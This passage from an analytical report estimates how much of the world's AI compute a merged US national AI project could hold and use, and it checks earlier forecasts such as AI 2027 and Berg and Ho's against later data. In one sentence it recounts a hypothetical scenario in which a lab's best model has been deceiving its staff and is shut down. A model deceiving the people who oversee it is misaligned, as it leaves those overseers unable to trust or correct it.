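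The hyperscalers' chips alone would therefore give the project well over half of the world's compute. The project would still have half even if more than a quarter of those chips were unavailable. This result is much more robust than the lab total because it doesn't depend on how Google and Meta divide their chips internally.

Most of the compute the labs don't use goes to ordinary commercial work. Epoch AI thinks the likely uses, besides recommender systems, include smaller developers' language models, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), image and video generation, biology and robotics. A fleet merger would take the chips used for all of this, at least nominally.

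### Other US owners and chips abroad

Beyond the hyperscalers, SpaceX owned nearly 3% of the world's AI compute, which brings the US total to at least 74%. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. The remaining fifth belonged to others, including CoreWeave, smaller cloud companies and other businesses in the United States and abroad. Epoch AI does not have a full breakdown of these owners.

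According to the chip-import data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, updated in November 2026, 72% of AI compute since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, which leaves about 18% for other countries.

Other counts by location give about the same US share. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), the United States hosted around 75% of high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the European Union less than 5%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which counts only large systems, also puts the US share at about three quarters.

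US owners' total is roughly the compute in the United States, minus any foreign-owned chips there, plus whatever US companies keep abroad. No published figure shows how much compute the US hyperscalers keep abroad. If US companies owned half of the 18% of the world's compute that is outside the United States and China, and foreign companies owned little inside the United States, the US total would be 81%. If US companies owned all of that 18%, it would be 90%. A fleet merger would therefore have held between 74% and 90% of the world's compute, with about 80% as a reasonable central estimate.

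This is approximate, since the two datasets cover different periods and smuggling makes both less accurate. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of all chips sold. The ownership data doesn't count these chips as Chinese, so some are probably in the unassigned fifth.

The project could easily use chips that US companies keep abroad, at least technically. Cloud customers already run work on distant machines, so a researcher in Virginia could use a server in Finland. For this reason, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* warns against inferring a system's users from its location. Political control would be harder, because a host government that objected to the project could cut off the site's power or forbid the work. Aschenbrenner's plan to bring allies into the project would reduce this risk in Britain or Japan, but not everywhere.

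Foreign sites may also be harder to defend. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that during the recent war between the United States and Iran, the Iranian military publicly threatened AI infrastructure in the Gulf, including OpenAI's Stargate data center in the United Arab Emirates. They rank the Emirates first among ten countries as a place to build AI data centers, just ahead of the United States, so the Gulf matters more for future capacity than for the chips running in 2025.

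Europe is a smaller part of the problem. By mid-2026, its major publicly reported AI data centers combined seemed to have less computing power than Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. That campus had about 670,000 H100e by then, perhaps 3% of the chips running worldwide. Ordinary cloud sites in Europe hold additional chips, but probably not enough to raise Europe's share much.

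Even if the project got no compute from abroad, it could have had about 72% of the world's compute, or a little less if it didn't take over foreign companies' chips in the United States. The table compares the possible mergers, using the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025.

| What the project takes | Million H100e | Share of chips running |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used by OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI | 3.5 | 22% |
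| Compute used by all five labs (lab merger) | 6.1 | 38% |
| The five labs' compute plus all of Google's and Meta's chips | 8.0–8.7 | 50–54% |
| All chips owned by the five hyperscalers | 11.2 | 70% |
| All chips in the United States | 11.5 | 72% |
| All chips with US owners (fleet merger) | about 13 | about 80% |

The fleet merger is about twice the size of the lab merger and more than seven times what OpenAI was using.

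### The shares at the end of 2026

The labs' share has probably grown since then, mainly because of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company's 2026 compute budget was $50 billion, about three times its 2025 spending. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $6.8 billion on cloud compute in all of 2025.

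Some of the extra money goes to higher prices rather than more compute. The price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic seems to be paying SpaceX well above the usual rate. But some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of the year. Epoch AI infers from this that their compute will grow about fourfold in 2026, since newer chips do more computation per watt.

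World compute is growing more slowly. On the trend in chip sales, about 39 million H100e will be running at the end of December 2026, 2.4 times as many as a year earlier. That gives a rough estimate of the labs' current share:

| Lab | End of 2025 (million H100e) | End of 2026, projected (million H100e) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 7.0 | Fourfold growth |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 4.8 | Fourfold growth |
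| SpaceXAI | 0.6 | 1.4 | Colossus 2 expands, less the chips SpaceX rents out |
| DeepMind and Meta's lab | 2.6 | 6.3 | Same share of world compute as in 2025 |
| Sum | 6.1 | 19.5 | |
| Share of chips running | 38% | 50% | |

If OpenAI and Anthropic only tripled their compute, the total would be 16.5 million H100e, or 42%. So if the labs merged today, they would probably hold between 42% and 50% of the world's compute, though this range depends on 2025 figures that are considerably uncertain. The assumption about DeepMind and Meta's lab is the weakest, because no one has published a 2026 estimate for either. Meta may have shifted more of its chips to frontier AI, and it has signed large contracts to rent compute from cloud companies. Google may have shifted chips away from DeepMind, as some observers think it has lost confidence in the lab.

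The fleet merger's share has probably changed much less, because when Anthropic rents more of Amazon's chips, the labs' total rises without changing the US owners' total. The largest US technology companies expected to spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026, or about two thirds of the almost $1 trillion for data centers worldwide, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. That fraction is close to the hyperscalers' share of existing compute.

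Google also seems to be keeping up. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI. If world sales followed their trend, that was about 25% of the AI compute sold in those three months, the same as Google's share of the existing stock. Anthropic planned to buy many of these chips outright in 2026, so Google may not own all of them, but they would still count toward a fleet merger.

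## How did earlier forecasts of a merged project reach their figures?

Two forecasts from 2025 estimated how large a merged US project would be by late 2027. In the scenario AI 2027, the project has 50% of the world's AI compute. Two authors writing for Epoch AI gave a national project 27 million H100e, or about 28% of the compute likely to be running at the end of 2027. Both forecasts started from the compute US companies were expected to have, but they left out different parts of it.

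### AI 2027: from 20% to 50%

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which a leading US company, OpenBrain, uses 20% of the world's AI compute by August 2027. US companies together have 70%, and OpenBrain's Chinese rival has 10%. The White House draws up a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act to take the trailing US companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share to 50%.

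The merger happens in only one of the scenario's two endings. In that ending, OpenBrain discovers that its best model has been deceiving its staff. It shuts the model down and spends October training a safer but less capable one, while China catches up. In November the president uses the DPA to close the AI projects of the five leading US rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

The companies agree to the merger. Their leaders don't sue, accept token payments for the compute, and join the merged company along with much of their staff. Kokotajlo and colleagues think that acting against the CEOs' wishes would be "a huge political and legal nightmare", which seems right given how little courts have said about the DPA's power to reallocate data centers. So the 50% figure assumes a voluntary merger with the DPA in the background, and a contested merger might command a much smaller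 share.

Kokotajlo and colleagues judge that OpenBrain could easily integrate 50% of the world's compute, out of the 70% that US companies have. It would have to leave the other 20 percentage points because some of those chips are scattered among small clusters, some run critical applications, and others would be too hard to gather and bring up to the project's security standards. The footnote explaining this doesn't break down the 20 points, so they look like a rounded judgment. On these figures, a project could use about five sevenths of the country's AI compute.

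AI 2027's compute supplement projects about 80 million H100e worldwide in the autumn of 2027, so the merger takes OpenBrain from about 16 million H100e to 40 million. A footnote in the scenario gives OpenBrain 100 million H100e in September, but this is probably a mistake, because the supplement gives 100 million as the world total at the end of the year and about 12 million for the leading company that summer.

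### Where the shares come from

Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, wrote the supplement and began with the world's stock of chips. He expected computing speed per square millimeter of chip to grow 1.35-fold a year and the total area of AI chips produced to grow 1.65-fold. Two specialized steps, making fast memory and packaging it with the processor, limited production. Multiplying the two rates gives growth of just over 2.2-fold a year, which would take the stock from 10 million H100e in early 2025 to roughly 100 million at the end of 2027.

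Dean then divided the stock among its users, assuming for illustration that OpenAI would be the leader. The table compares his figures with the shares of running compute at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's later estimates.

| Lab | AI 2027's estimate for end of 2024 | Share at end of 2025, from Epoch AI's data | AI 2027's projection for end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 11% | 20% |
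| Google's frontier AI work | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 2% | 4% | 9% or 12% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 7% | 11% |
| Meta's frontier AI work | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Sum | 21% | 38% | 62% or 65% |

Dean gives SpaceXAI, then called xAI, 12% for 2027 as a user and 9% as an owner, but the two shares should be equal because he expects it to use exactly the chips it owns. He probably intended 9%, since the owners' shares add up to 100% with that figure.

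The scenario gives the merged project 50%, although a merger of all five labs would bring together 62% or 65%. Most of the gap probably arises because the president sells OpenBrain only "most" of the rivals' compute. OpenBrain gains 30 percentage points, and the four rivals in the table have 42 to 45 between them, so OpenBrain would be getting about 70% of their chips. (The scenario has a fifth rival, whose chips would have to come from the 11% that Dean assigns to the rest of the United States.) The labs' remaining chips would then be part of the 20 points outside the project.

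Timing may explain a little more. The merger takes place in November, and AI 2027's supplement gives the leader an average share of 18% between August and December. The other labs were probably also slightly below their year-end shares.

The US total of 70% is harder to reconcile with the supplement. Dean expected users in China to have about 13% of the world's compute and users in other foreign countries 11%, which leaves 76% for users in the United States. US companies own 87% in his projection, which is higher because they rent some of their chips to foreign customers. The 70% may be a rounded figure for compute located in the United States. If so, it was a good forecast, since Epoch AI finds that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up there. But if US companies own 87%, a project with 50% would leave out 37 percentage points, nearly twice the 20 that the scenario suggests.

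The scenario also barely covers the cloud companies; the president negotiates only with the companies building advanced AI. Dean expected the leading lab to own only about 6% of the world's compute at the end of 2027, so it would rent roughly 14 of its 20 percentage points. Microsoft and Amazon would own 18% each and rent much of it to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic can't sell chips that belong to Amazon, so the project would also need Amazon's agreement or a priority order.

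### How the forecast has held up

Dean's forecast that 18 million H100e would be available worldwide at the end of 2025 was close. By then 20 million had been sold, and Epoch AI thinks about 16 million of those were running, so the forecast was 10% below the number sold and about 13% above the number running. If installation was slow and only 12 million were running, the forecast was 50% too high.

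The two counts differ in what they include, but not in ways that change the result much. Dean's minimum efficiency for a chip would exclude Nvidia's H20 and Google's TPU v5e if applied strictly. Epoch AI counts both, but they added up to only about 600,000 H100e by the end of 2024. Dean also assumed that chips last about four years, while Epoch AI doesn't subtract old chips.

His forecast of the leader's share was also close. The supplement gives the leading lab 9% of the world's compute between July 2025 and February 2026, which would be 1.6 million H100e out of 18 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million in December.

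The scenario itself was less accurate on this point. It gives OpenBrain 2.5 million H100e and 2 gigawatts of power in late 2025. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts, but 2.5 million H100e is above the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's compute, about 2.2 million. Kokotajlo and colleagues assumed 800 watts per H100e, but OpenAI's fleet needed about 1,120.

Dean seems to have underestimated the whole industry's power needs for the same reason. He expected AI data centers to need 15 gigawatts in 2025. The compute forecast for *Europe 2031*, a later scenario that draws heavily on AI 2027's, puts capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, but it is a reason to be suspicious of forecasts that convert chips into gigawatts.

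In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project reported that progress on the quantitative measures in its AI 2027 scenario was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, but that compute growth was mostly on schedule. The largest training run was a possible exception, because the team's best guess was that no lab had yet done one substantially larger than the run behind GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

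They also found the race closer than they had predicted. In the scenario, OpenBrain led its US rivals by three to nine months, but the real gap between the top companies looked more like zero to two months. A close race matters because the scenario's merger depends on there being an obvious company to receive everyone else's chips. By Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI had only slightly more compute than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, and Anthropic is catching up. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

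The five labs' combined share has so far followed Dean's path. A straight line from 21% at the end of 2024 to 65% at the end of 2027 passes through 36% at the end of 2025 and 50% at the end of 2026. The actual share was about 38% at the end of 2025 and is probably between 42% and 50% now.

The projection is weakest on Google. Dean expected Google's share of the world's chips to fall to 18%, with 90% of them going to frontier AI. At the end of 2025, Google had about a quarter of the world's compute, and DeepMind was using a bit less than half of it. The two errors roughly cancel out so far. But if Google keeps a quarter of the world's compute, DeepMind would need nearly two thirds of it to reach Dean's 16%, and Google would have to free up those chips by cutting back its cloud business or its advertising systems.

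### The world's stock at the end of 2027

Dean's figure of 100 million H100e still looks reasonable. If quarterly chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year from about 4 million H100e in late 2025, companies will sell about 29 million H100e in 2026 and 73 million in 2027. The total sold would then reach about 123 million by the end of 2027. If installation takes one quarter, about 98 million of those would be running by then.

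That rate of growth may not last. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has been slowing since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026, and Dean expected Rubin to be the standard chip of 2027. *Europe 2031* assumes that growth in power capacity will fall from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, mostly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

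Even if quarterly sales stopped growing at the level projected for the third quarter of 2026, about 8 million H100e, roughly 71 million H100e would be running at the end of 2027.

### Berg and Ho's Apollo-scale budget

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, asked how large a training run a national project could carry out by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would start the project and pool private companies' compute, and that spending would reach the same fraction of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. They neither recommended nor predicted such a project. They also took money and political support as given so they could focus on physical limits such as electricity.

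At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP, or about $122 billion a year at today's scale. Apollo's peak was 0.8%, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho used the higher figure for three years and worked out what it would buy:

- They set aside 20% for costs other than hardware.
- An H100 delivers about 22 billion 16-bit operations per second for each dollar it costs, and they assumed that newer chips would improve on this by 30% a year. Three years of spending would then buy 1.7e22 operations per second (17 followed by 21 zeros).
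- Switching to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed.
- The project would use all of these chips for a single training run lasting 100 days, at 40% of their rated speed.

The result is a run of 1.2e29 operations. By the H100's rated speed, the hardware would amount to about 17 million H100e.

Berg and Ho calculated the better-known figure of 27 million H100e from Nvidia's sales, not from the Apollo budget. They multiplied Nvidia's data center revenue in 2023 and 2024 by the US share of the world's AI compute and subtracted depreciation, which gave $99 billion of existing hardware. They then extended the revenue trend and got about $230 billion a year in new hardware for the United States. Finally, they converted the existing and new hardware into H100e to get the total.

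The two routes are connected because $230 billion is close to $244 billion. Private companies were already on course to spend about as much, relative to the economy, as was spent on Apollo. The government could therefore have created an Apollo-scale project mainly by directing the companies' purchases to one place, adding little money of its own.

Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100e could support a training run of about 3e29 operations, but their headline figure is 2e29, which seems more accurate. The chips would perform about 1.8e29 operations under the assumptions they used for the Apollo budget (100 days, 8-bit arithmetic and 40% of rated speed). That is around 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, and nearly 500 times what xAI used for Grok 3, the largest run known when they wrote. They thought a national project could reach this size about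 two years earlier than on the existing trend.

The headline figure is best read as an upper limit for a fleet of 27 million H100e, because a project would probably not use all its chips for one run. AI 2027's supplement projects that the leading lab will spend only about 20% of its compute on training in late 2027, because experiments take 35% and generating training data takes 22%. A 100-day run on a fifth of the fleet would come to about 4e28 operations.

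### The 7.4 gigawatts

Berg and Ho calculated that the 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, compared with New York City's average consumption of 5.7. Their estimate is probably much too low. They started from a server with eight H100s, which needs 10,200 watts, added 10% for cooling and other overheads, and assumed that chips would become 40% more energy efficient each year. They also assumed 40% utilization, and their total makes sense only if they reduced the power to 40% as well. But a chip doing 40% of its rated arithmetic usually draws far more than 40% of its maximum power, because it keeps drawing power while it waits for data.

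Removing that factor gives 18.5 gigawatts. Other estimates are similar. AI 2027's supplement estimates 62 gigawatts for 100 million H100e at the end of 2027, or about 17 gigawatts for 27 million at the same ratio. If all the chips were Nvidia GB200s, the computing equipment alone would need about 22 gigawatts.

Berg and Ho argued that power would not be a serious obstacle, because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027 and the government could use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to speed up orders. They also considered expanding data centers in Abilene, Texas, and Homer City, Pennsylvania. Bringing either site up to 7.4 gigawatts would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's, and bringing it up to 18.5 gigawatts would take about 10% or 29%. They suggested that the government could also use the DPA to requisition power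 from nearby plants, but the law no longer allows this, so the government would have to rely on priority orders and allocation.

The larger figure is mainly a problem for a project that puts all its chips on one site. Berg and Ho deliberately assumed a single site because it is the hardest case. Chips in existing data centers already have electricity, so a merger that left them there would need no new power.

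### Why 27 million looks small now

The project's 27 million H100e would be 28% of the 98 million that may be running at the end of 2027. That is less than the five labs' share at the end of 2025, even though Berg and Ho meant the project to absorb most of the Nvidia compute in the United States. If chip sales stopped growing now, the project's share would still be only 38%.

Part of the explanation is that they counted only Nvidia's chips. They considered adding Google's, which they put at about 25% of AI computing capacity in mid-2024, but decided that this wouldn't change their conclusions. Leaving out Google's chips was reasonable for a question about training runs a thousand times larger than today's, but it matters more when estimating a share of the world's compute. Epoch AI gives Nvidia just over 60% of the total, and Google and Amazon much of the rest. Dividing 27 million by 60%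 gives about 45 million H100e for chips of all makes.

This is still well short of the roughly 70 million H100e that would be in the United States if it kept its 72% share. Depreciation probably accounts for some of the shortfall. Berg and Ho wrote off a quarter of each chip's value every year, which is sensible accounting but understates computing capacity, because a two-year-old chip is still as fast as it was when new.

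AI spending has also outgrown Berg and Ho's Apollo benchmark. Epoch AI expected the world's capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, equal to about 3% of US GDP. An Apollo-scale budget of $244 billion a year would be about a quarter of that. A government that spent this budget on its own chips and did not take over private fleets would therefore end up with a modest share of the world's compute. Its purchases would also push up prices, a problem Berg and Ho acknowledge, and rents have already risen.

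Their other main caveat is that the government might start a national project because of a war in Taiwan. Nvidia could then be unable to supply the chips, because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. Most of the $230 billion a year in new hardware would drop out of the calculation, and the project would have to rely on chips already in the country. It would be much smaller than planned, but its share of the world's compute might not fall, since nobody else could buy many chips either. Berg and Ho also warn that developers need time for trial runs before a very large training run, and that extra money can't shorten that time much. OpenAI's work on GPT-4.5 took longer than expected for similar reasons.

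### How much merging alone would add

In a footnote, Berg and Ho consider a project with no extra money or power that only brings existing compute under one organization. They estimate that this would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and move AI scaling forward by about a year. They don't say how they got the multiple or which chips they had in mind.

The multiple is the merged project's share of compute divided by the leader's share, so it is easy to check against later data. The 2026 figures in this table are projections that assume OpenAI's compute grows fourfold this year.

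| Merger | Leader's share before | Merged share | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five labs, end of 2025 | 11% | 38% | 3.5 |
| Five labs plus all of Google's and Meta's chips, end of 2025 | 11% | 50–54% | 4.6–5.0 |
| All chips with US owners, end of 2025 | 11% | about 80% | 7.5 |
| Five labs, end of 2026 | 18% | 50% | 2.8 |
| All chips with US owners, end of 2026 | 18% | about 80% | 4.5 |
| AI 2027's merger, November 2027 | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |

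At the end of 2025, four to five times the leader's compute fit a project that combined the labs with all of Google's and Meta's fleets. It was too high for a lab merger and too low for a fleet merger. Epoch AI's ownership data gives a similar middle result if the leader is the largest chip owner instead of the largest lab. The five hyperscalers have 71% of the world's compute and Google has about 25%, so their merged fleets would have nearly three times Google's current compute.

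The multiples are shrinking because the leading lab's compute is growing faster than the world's. OpenAI gains less from a merger when it has 18% of the world's compute than when it had 11%. AI 2027 has the smallest multiple in the table for this reason, and because its project leaves out 20 percentage points of US compute.

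## How much of the merged compute could one project use?

A merged project would control far more compute than it could devote to its own research. If the five labs had merged at the end of 2025 and kept their products running, they could have used roughly 2.7 million of their 6.1 million H100e for research. A fleet merger could have used about 4.5 million of its 13 million. Several inputs to these estimates are guesses. Serving customers would reduce the compute available for research the most. Mixed chips and security upgrades would reduce it less, and those losses would shrink over time.

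### Existing customers

Serving around a billion people took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The other half, close to 900,000 H100e, went to research and training. That share was higher in 2024, when inference accounted for $1.8 billion (31%) of the $5.8 billion in compute spending that Epoch AI counts.

OpenAI's accounts suggest that research may have taken slightly more than half of its compute spending in 2025. TechSpot reports that the company's cost of revenue, which is probably mostly the cost of running its models, was $7.5 billion, and that $10.6 billion of its research and development spending went to Microsoft. If all of that money went to compute, research took 59%. But the two sums total $18.1 billion, more than the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute, so some of the money must have gone to something else.

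Anthropic spends a larger share of its compute budget on research. In 2025, it spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference, a 60–40 split, according to Epoch AI. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.9 billion on compute, less than a third of it on serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

The other three labs haven't published a split. Epoch AI infers from Alphabet's research budget that DeepMind used about 1 million H100e for R&D, though it calls the evidence weak. The table uses Anthropic's 60% for Meta's lab and SpaceXAI. Their real shares could be higher, because labs with few paying customers need little compute to serve them. MiniMax and Z.ai, two small Chinese developers, spent 79% and 95% of their compute budgets on R&D.

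| Lab, end of 2025 | Compute used (million H100e) | Research share | Research compute (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 50% | 0.87 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 63% | 1.00 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 60% | 0.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 60% (assumed) | 0.60 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 60% (assumed) | 0.37 |
| Sum | 6.13 | 58% | 3.56 |

A merged project that kept every service running would have had about 3.6 million H100e for research, four times as much as OpenAI had. If it had cut off all customers, it would have had 6.1 million, seven times as much as OpenAI. The 3.6 million estimate could reasonably range from 3.1 million, if all five labs split their compute evenly between research and serving customers, to about 4.1 million, if research took two thirds.

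Cutting off customers would be expensive. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), so its customers paid for its research chips as well as the chips that served them. Without customers, the government would have to replace that money, and many businesses would lose software they depend on. The project might instead end free services, or move the users of all five labs' chatbots to a smaller model that needs fewer chips.

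Any chips the project freed would be useful right away, because much AI research consists of running models. In a supplement to AI 2027, Dean guesses that a leading lab in 2025 used 40% of its compute for training runs, 20% for generating training data and 5% for experiments. Chips that had been running models for customers could generate training data with little change.

A project more worried about safety than speed could instead move compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety research, as Larsen and Dean (2026) propose for labs in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In their made-up example of a lab's compute use, 64% goes to capabilities research and 19% to customers, and 7% is idle. If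 real labs resemble the example, cutting off customers after a merger would free less compute than the table suggests.

### Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips

The five labs' compute at the end of 2025 came from at least four chip designers. Nvidia GPUs provided about 3.9 million H100e, Google's TPUs 1.5 million, Amazon's Trainium2 chips 0.5 million and AMD GPUs 0.2 million. This breakdown assumes that DeepMind and Meta's lab used the same mix of chips as their parent companies, and that Anthropic's chips other than Trainium2 were half Nvidia and half Google.

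Engineers can copy a trained model's numbers to any of these chips, but the software that runs the model is harder to move. An Nvidia GPU has many small processors, which programmers control through CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. A TPU has a few large grids of multipliers, and a program called a compiler plans in advance how data will flow through them. Trainium has its own compiler and tools. To make a model run fast on a new type of chip, engineers have to rewrite its kernels, the short programs that do its heaviest arithmetic, because chips differ in how much fast memory they have and where it is.

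Engineers also have to check that the model still gives the same answers, because chips and compilers round numbers differently. In September 2025 Anthropic traced some of Claude's bad answers to a compiler bug on its TPU servers that occasionally made the model drop the most likely next word.

Anthropic has gone furthest in solving this problem. Its software assigns work among Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and according to Forlini it took "years of significant investment to build". A merged project that adopted Anthropic's models and software could use nearly all its chips fairly quickly. If it adopted OpenAI's instead, 2.2 million H100e, or 36% of the total, would come from chips for which OpenAI had written little software.

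Those chips wouldn't have to sit idle in the meantime. TPUs already run Gemini and Claude, so they could keep serving customers while Nvidia chips took on more research. This work is easy to split across different kinds of chips because each copy of a model runs on its own small group of chips and doesn't need to communicate with the other copies. Separate experiments are also independent. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks, can be split fairly naturally too, with one group of chips running the attempts and another updating the model.

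A single large training run is much harder to spread over different chips. In the usual method, thousands of chips each process part of the data, average their results and begin the next step together. Slow chips hold up fast ones unless engineers divide the work in exact proportion to speed. Nvidia's and Google's chips also use incompatible high-speed links, so results would have to pass between them over a slower network. A project would probably do its largest run on one type of chip, and perhaps on one generation, since newer chips are much faster.

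Using a mix of chips would therefore take engineering time and reduce efficiency somewhat, but few chips would be useless. A reasonable guess is a 10% loss in the first year, or 5% if the project starts from Anthropic's software and 20% if it has to adapt OpenAI's.

### Training at several sites

The labs' chips are also spread among many data centers, which matters mainly for a training run too large for any single site. Serving models, generating data and running experiments are little affected because they fit within one site.

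In such a run, each site would hold a full copy of the model and train it on different data. After each step, the sites would exchange gradients, the small corrections that training makes to the model's numbers. For a model with a trillion numbers, at two bytes per correction, each site would have to send 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits.

Suppose a link between two sites carries 1 terabit per second, each training step takes 20 seconds, and sending the gradients takes another 16 seconds. If the chips wait for the transfer, they are idle 44% of the time. A link ten times as fast would cut that to 7%. The sites could also exchange updates less often. Exchanging them once every 100 steps would leave the chips idle less than 1% of the time even on the slower link, but the two sites' copies of the model would drift apart between exchanges and might learn less from the same data.

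Delay is less of a problem as long as each site has a complete copy of the model. Light takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 4,000 kilometers through optical fiber, which is negligible next to a 20-second step. But splitting one copy between the sites would make training far too slow. Chips that share a layer have to exchange results several times per layer, so a model with 100 layers might need 400 exchanges for each small batch of data. At 20 milliseconds each, these would add 8 seconds per batch, whereas inside a data center each exchange takes microseconds.

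Labs already train single models across several data centers. Google trained Gemini Ultra this way in 2023, and OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had done the same with GPT-4.5. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated fiber network for training models across its new Fairwater data centers, including those in Wisconsin and Atlanta. Dean was more doubtful in AI 2027's supplement. OpenAI was renting from at least three companies, and he thought its sites were probably not linked well enough for a run on more than about 100,000 H100s. OpenAI hasn't said how many chips it used to train GPT-4.5, so that run doesn't refute his estimate.

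Training methods that need less communication between sites have improved, but researchers have mostly tested them on small models. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo lets sites train separately for hundreds of steps before they share their updates. A version from January 2025 sends these updates in pieces while training continues, which reduced the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold for models with up to a few billion parameters. In May 2025 the startup Prime Intellect used computers around the world for reinforcement learning on a model with 32 billion parameters. Frontier models are probably many times larger, and small losses in learning efficiency could grow with model size.

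In October 2025, Epoch AI modeled a much larger case, a 10-gigawatt training run across sites thousands of kilometers apart, and judged it feasible without a large increase in cost or training time. It assumed a purpose-built network. A project that had just merged Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX sites would have to connect them first, and laying new fiber could take too long.

A merged project might not need to spread a training run across distant sites. Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic held 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, enough for a run about eight times the size of Grok 3's under Berg and Ho's assumptions. Colossus 2 now has about three times as much compute. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100e could support dozens of GPT-4-sized runs at once, so a merged project would have plenty of useful work that fits within single sites. Distance therefore limits the size of the project's largest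 training run more than it limits how much compute the project can use, and the estimates below don't deduct for it.

### Security upgrades

Harris and Harris found existing data centers easy to sabotage and full of components that are hard to trust. If the project kept its most valuable models only in secure buildings, it could not use many of its chips for those models at first. Guards, fences and staff vetting can be added within months, and technicians can work on one hall at a time. Replacing suspect controllers in hundreds of thousands of servers would take longer, and the servers would be out of use during the work.

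Much of the labs' compute is at a few large sites, which would make it easier to secure. Amazon's campuses in Indiana and Mississippi and the two Colossus sites held about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 20% of the five labs' total, according to Epoch AI's figures. Upgrading security at these four sites alone would have given the project more compute than OpenAI had for all its research. The rest would be harder to secure, especially where a lab rents part of a building it shares with other customers.

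Models that the public already uses need less protection than secret research, so they could stay at the least secure sites. If serving customers takes 42% of the compute, the project could leave many buildings without security upgrades. If it cut off its customers to do more secret research, it would need to secure nearly everything.

AI 2027 gives no separate figure for security within the 20 percentage points it excludes. The middle estimate below assumes that security work makes 15% of the research compute unavailable during the first year, with a range of 5% to 30%.

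### Recommender systems and cloud customers

A fleet merger would add about 6.9 million H100e to what the labs already use. Most of these chips have other users.

Meta's recommender systems used about 0.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Google's advertising, search, maps and other internal services used about 0.7 million, excluding DeepMind's share. Both figures are based on Epoch AI's uncertain estimates of how the two companies divide their chips. Meta says its systems make trillions of recommendations a day, and they support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year. Epoch AI notes that Meta credits them with much of a recent 5% rise in the time people spend on Facebook and a 30% rise in the time they spend on Instagram videos.

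Taking these 1.5 million H100e would make recommendations worse, which would harm the public less than losing cloud services. Meta could go back to simpler systems and still show advertisements, though it would lose some revenue. However, the government has weaker legal powers over these in-house chips than over rented ones.

That leaves about 5.4 million H100e, mostly rented to cloud customers or owned by smaller US companies. Epoch AI points out that long-term contracts tie up much of the cloud supply. The government could override them with priority orders, but that would take compute from smaller AI developers, drug researchers and ordinary businesses, who would complain to Congress. Priority orders for new chips would be less disruptive. The world's compute is more than doubling each year, so a project that claimed most new capacity could soon outgrow one that took existing capacity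 from customers.

The project's share of the 6.9 million would depend mainly on how urgent the government thinks the situation is. A third seems plausible if officials treat the situation as a serious national priority but not a war. In wartime they might take three quarters, which is close to the five sevenths of US compute that the project in AI 2027 uses.

### A range for usable compute

The table combines these deductions. "Usable" means available for the project's own research during its first year, using the chips that were running at the end of 2025. The research shares are based on the labs continuing to serve their customers in the low and middle columns and stopping in the high column. All percentages other than the research shares are assumptions.

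| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs' compute (million H100e) | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Share available for research | 50% | 58% | 100% |
| Share of other US-owned chips taken (fleet merger only) | 10% | 33% | 75% |
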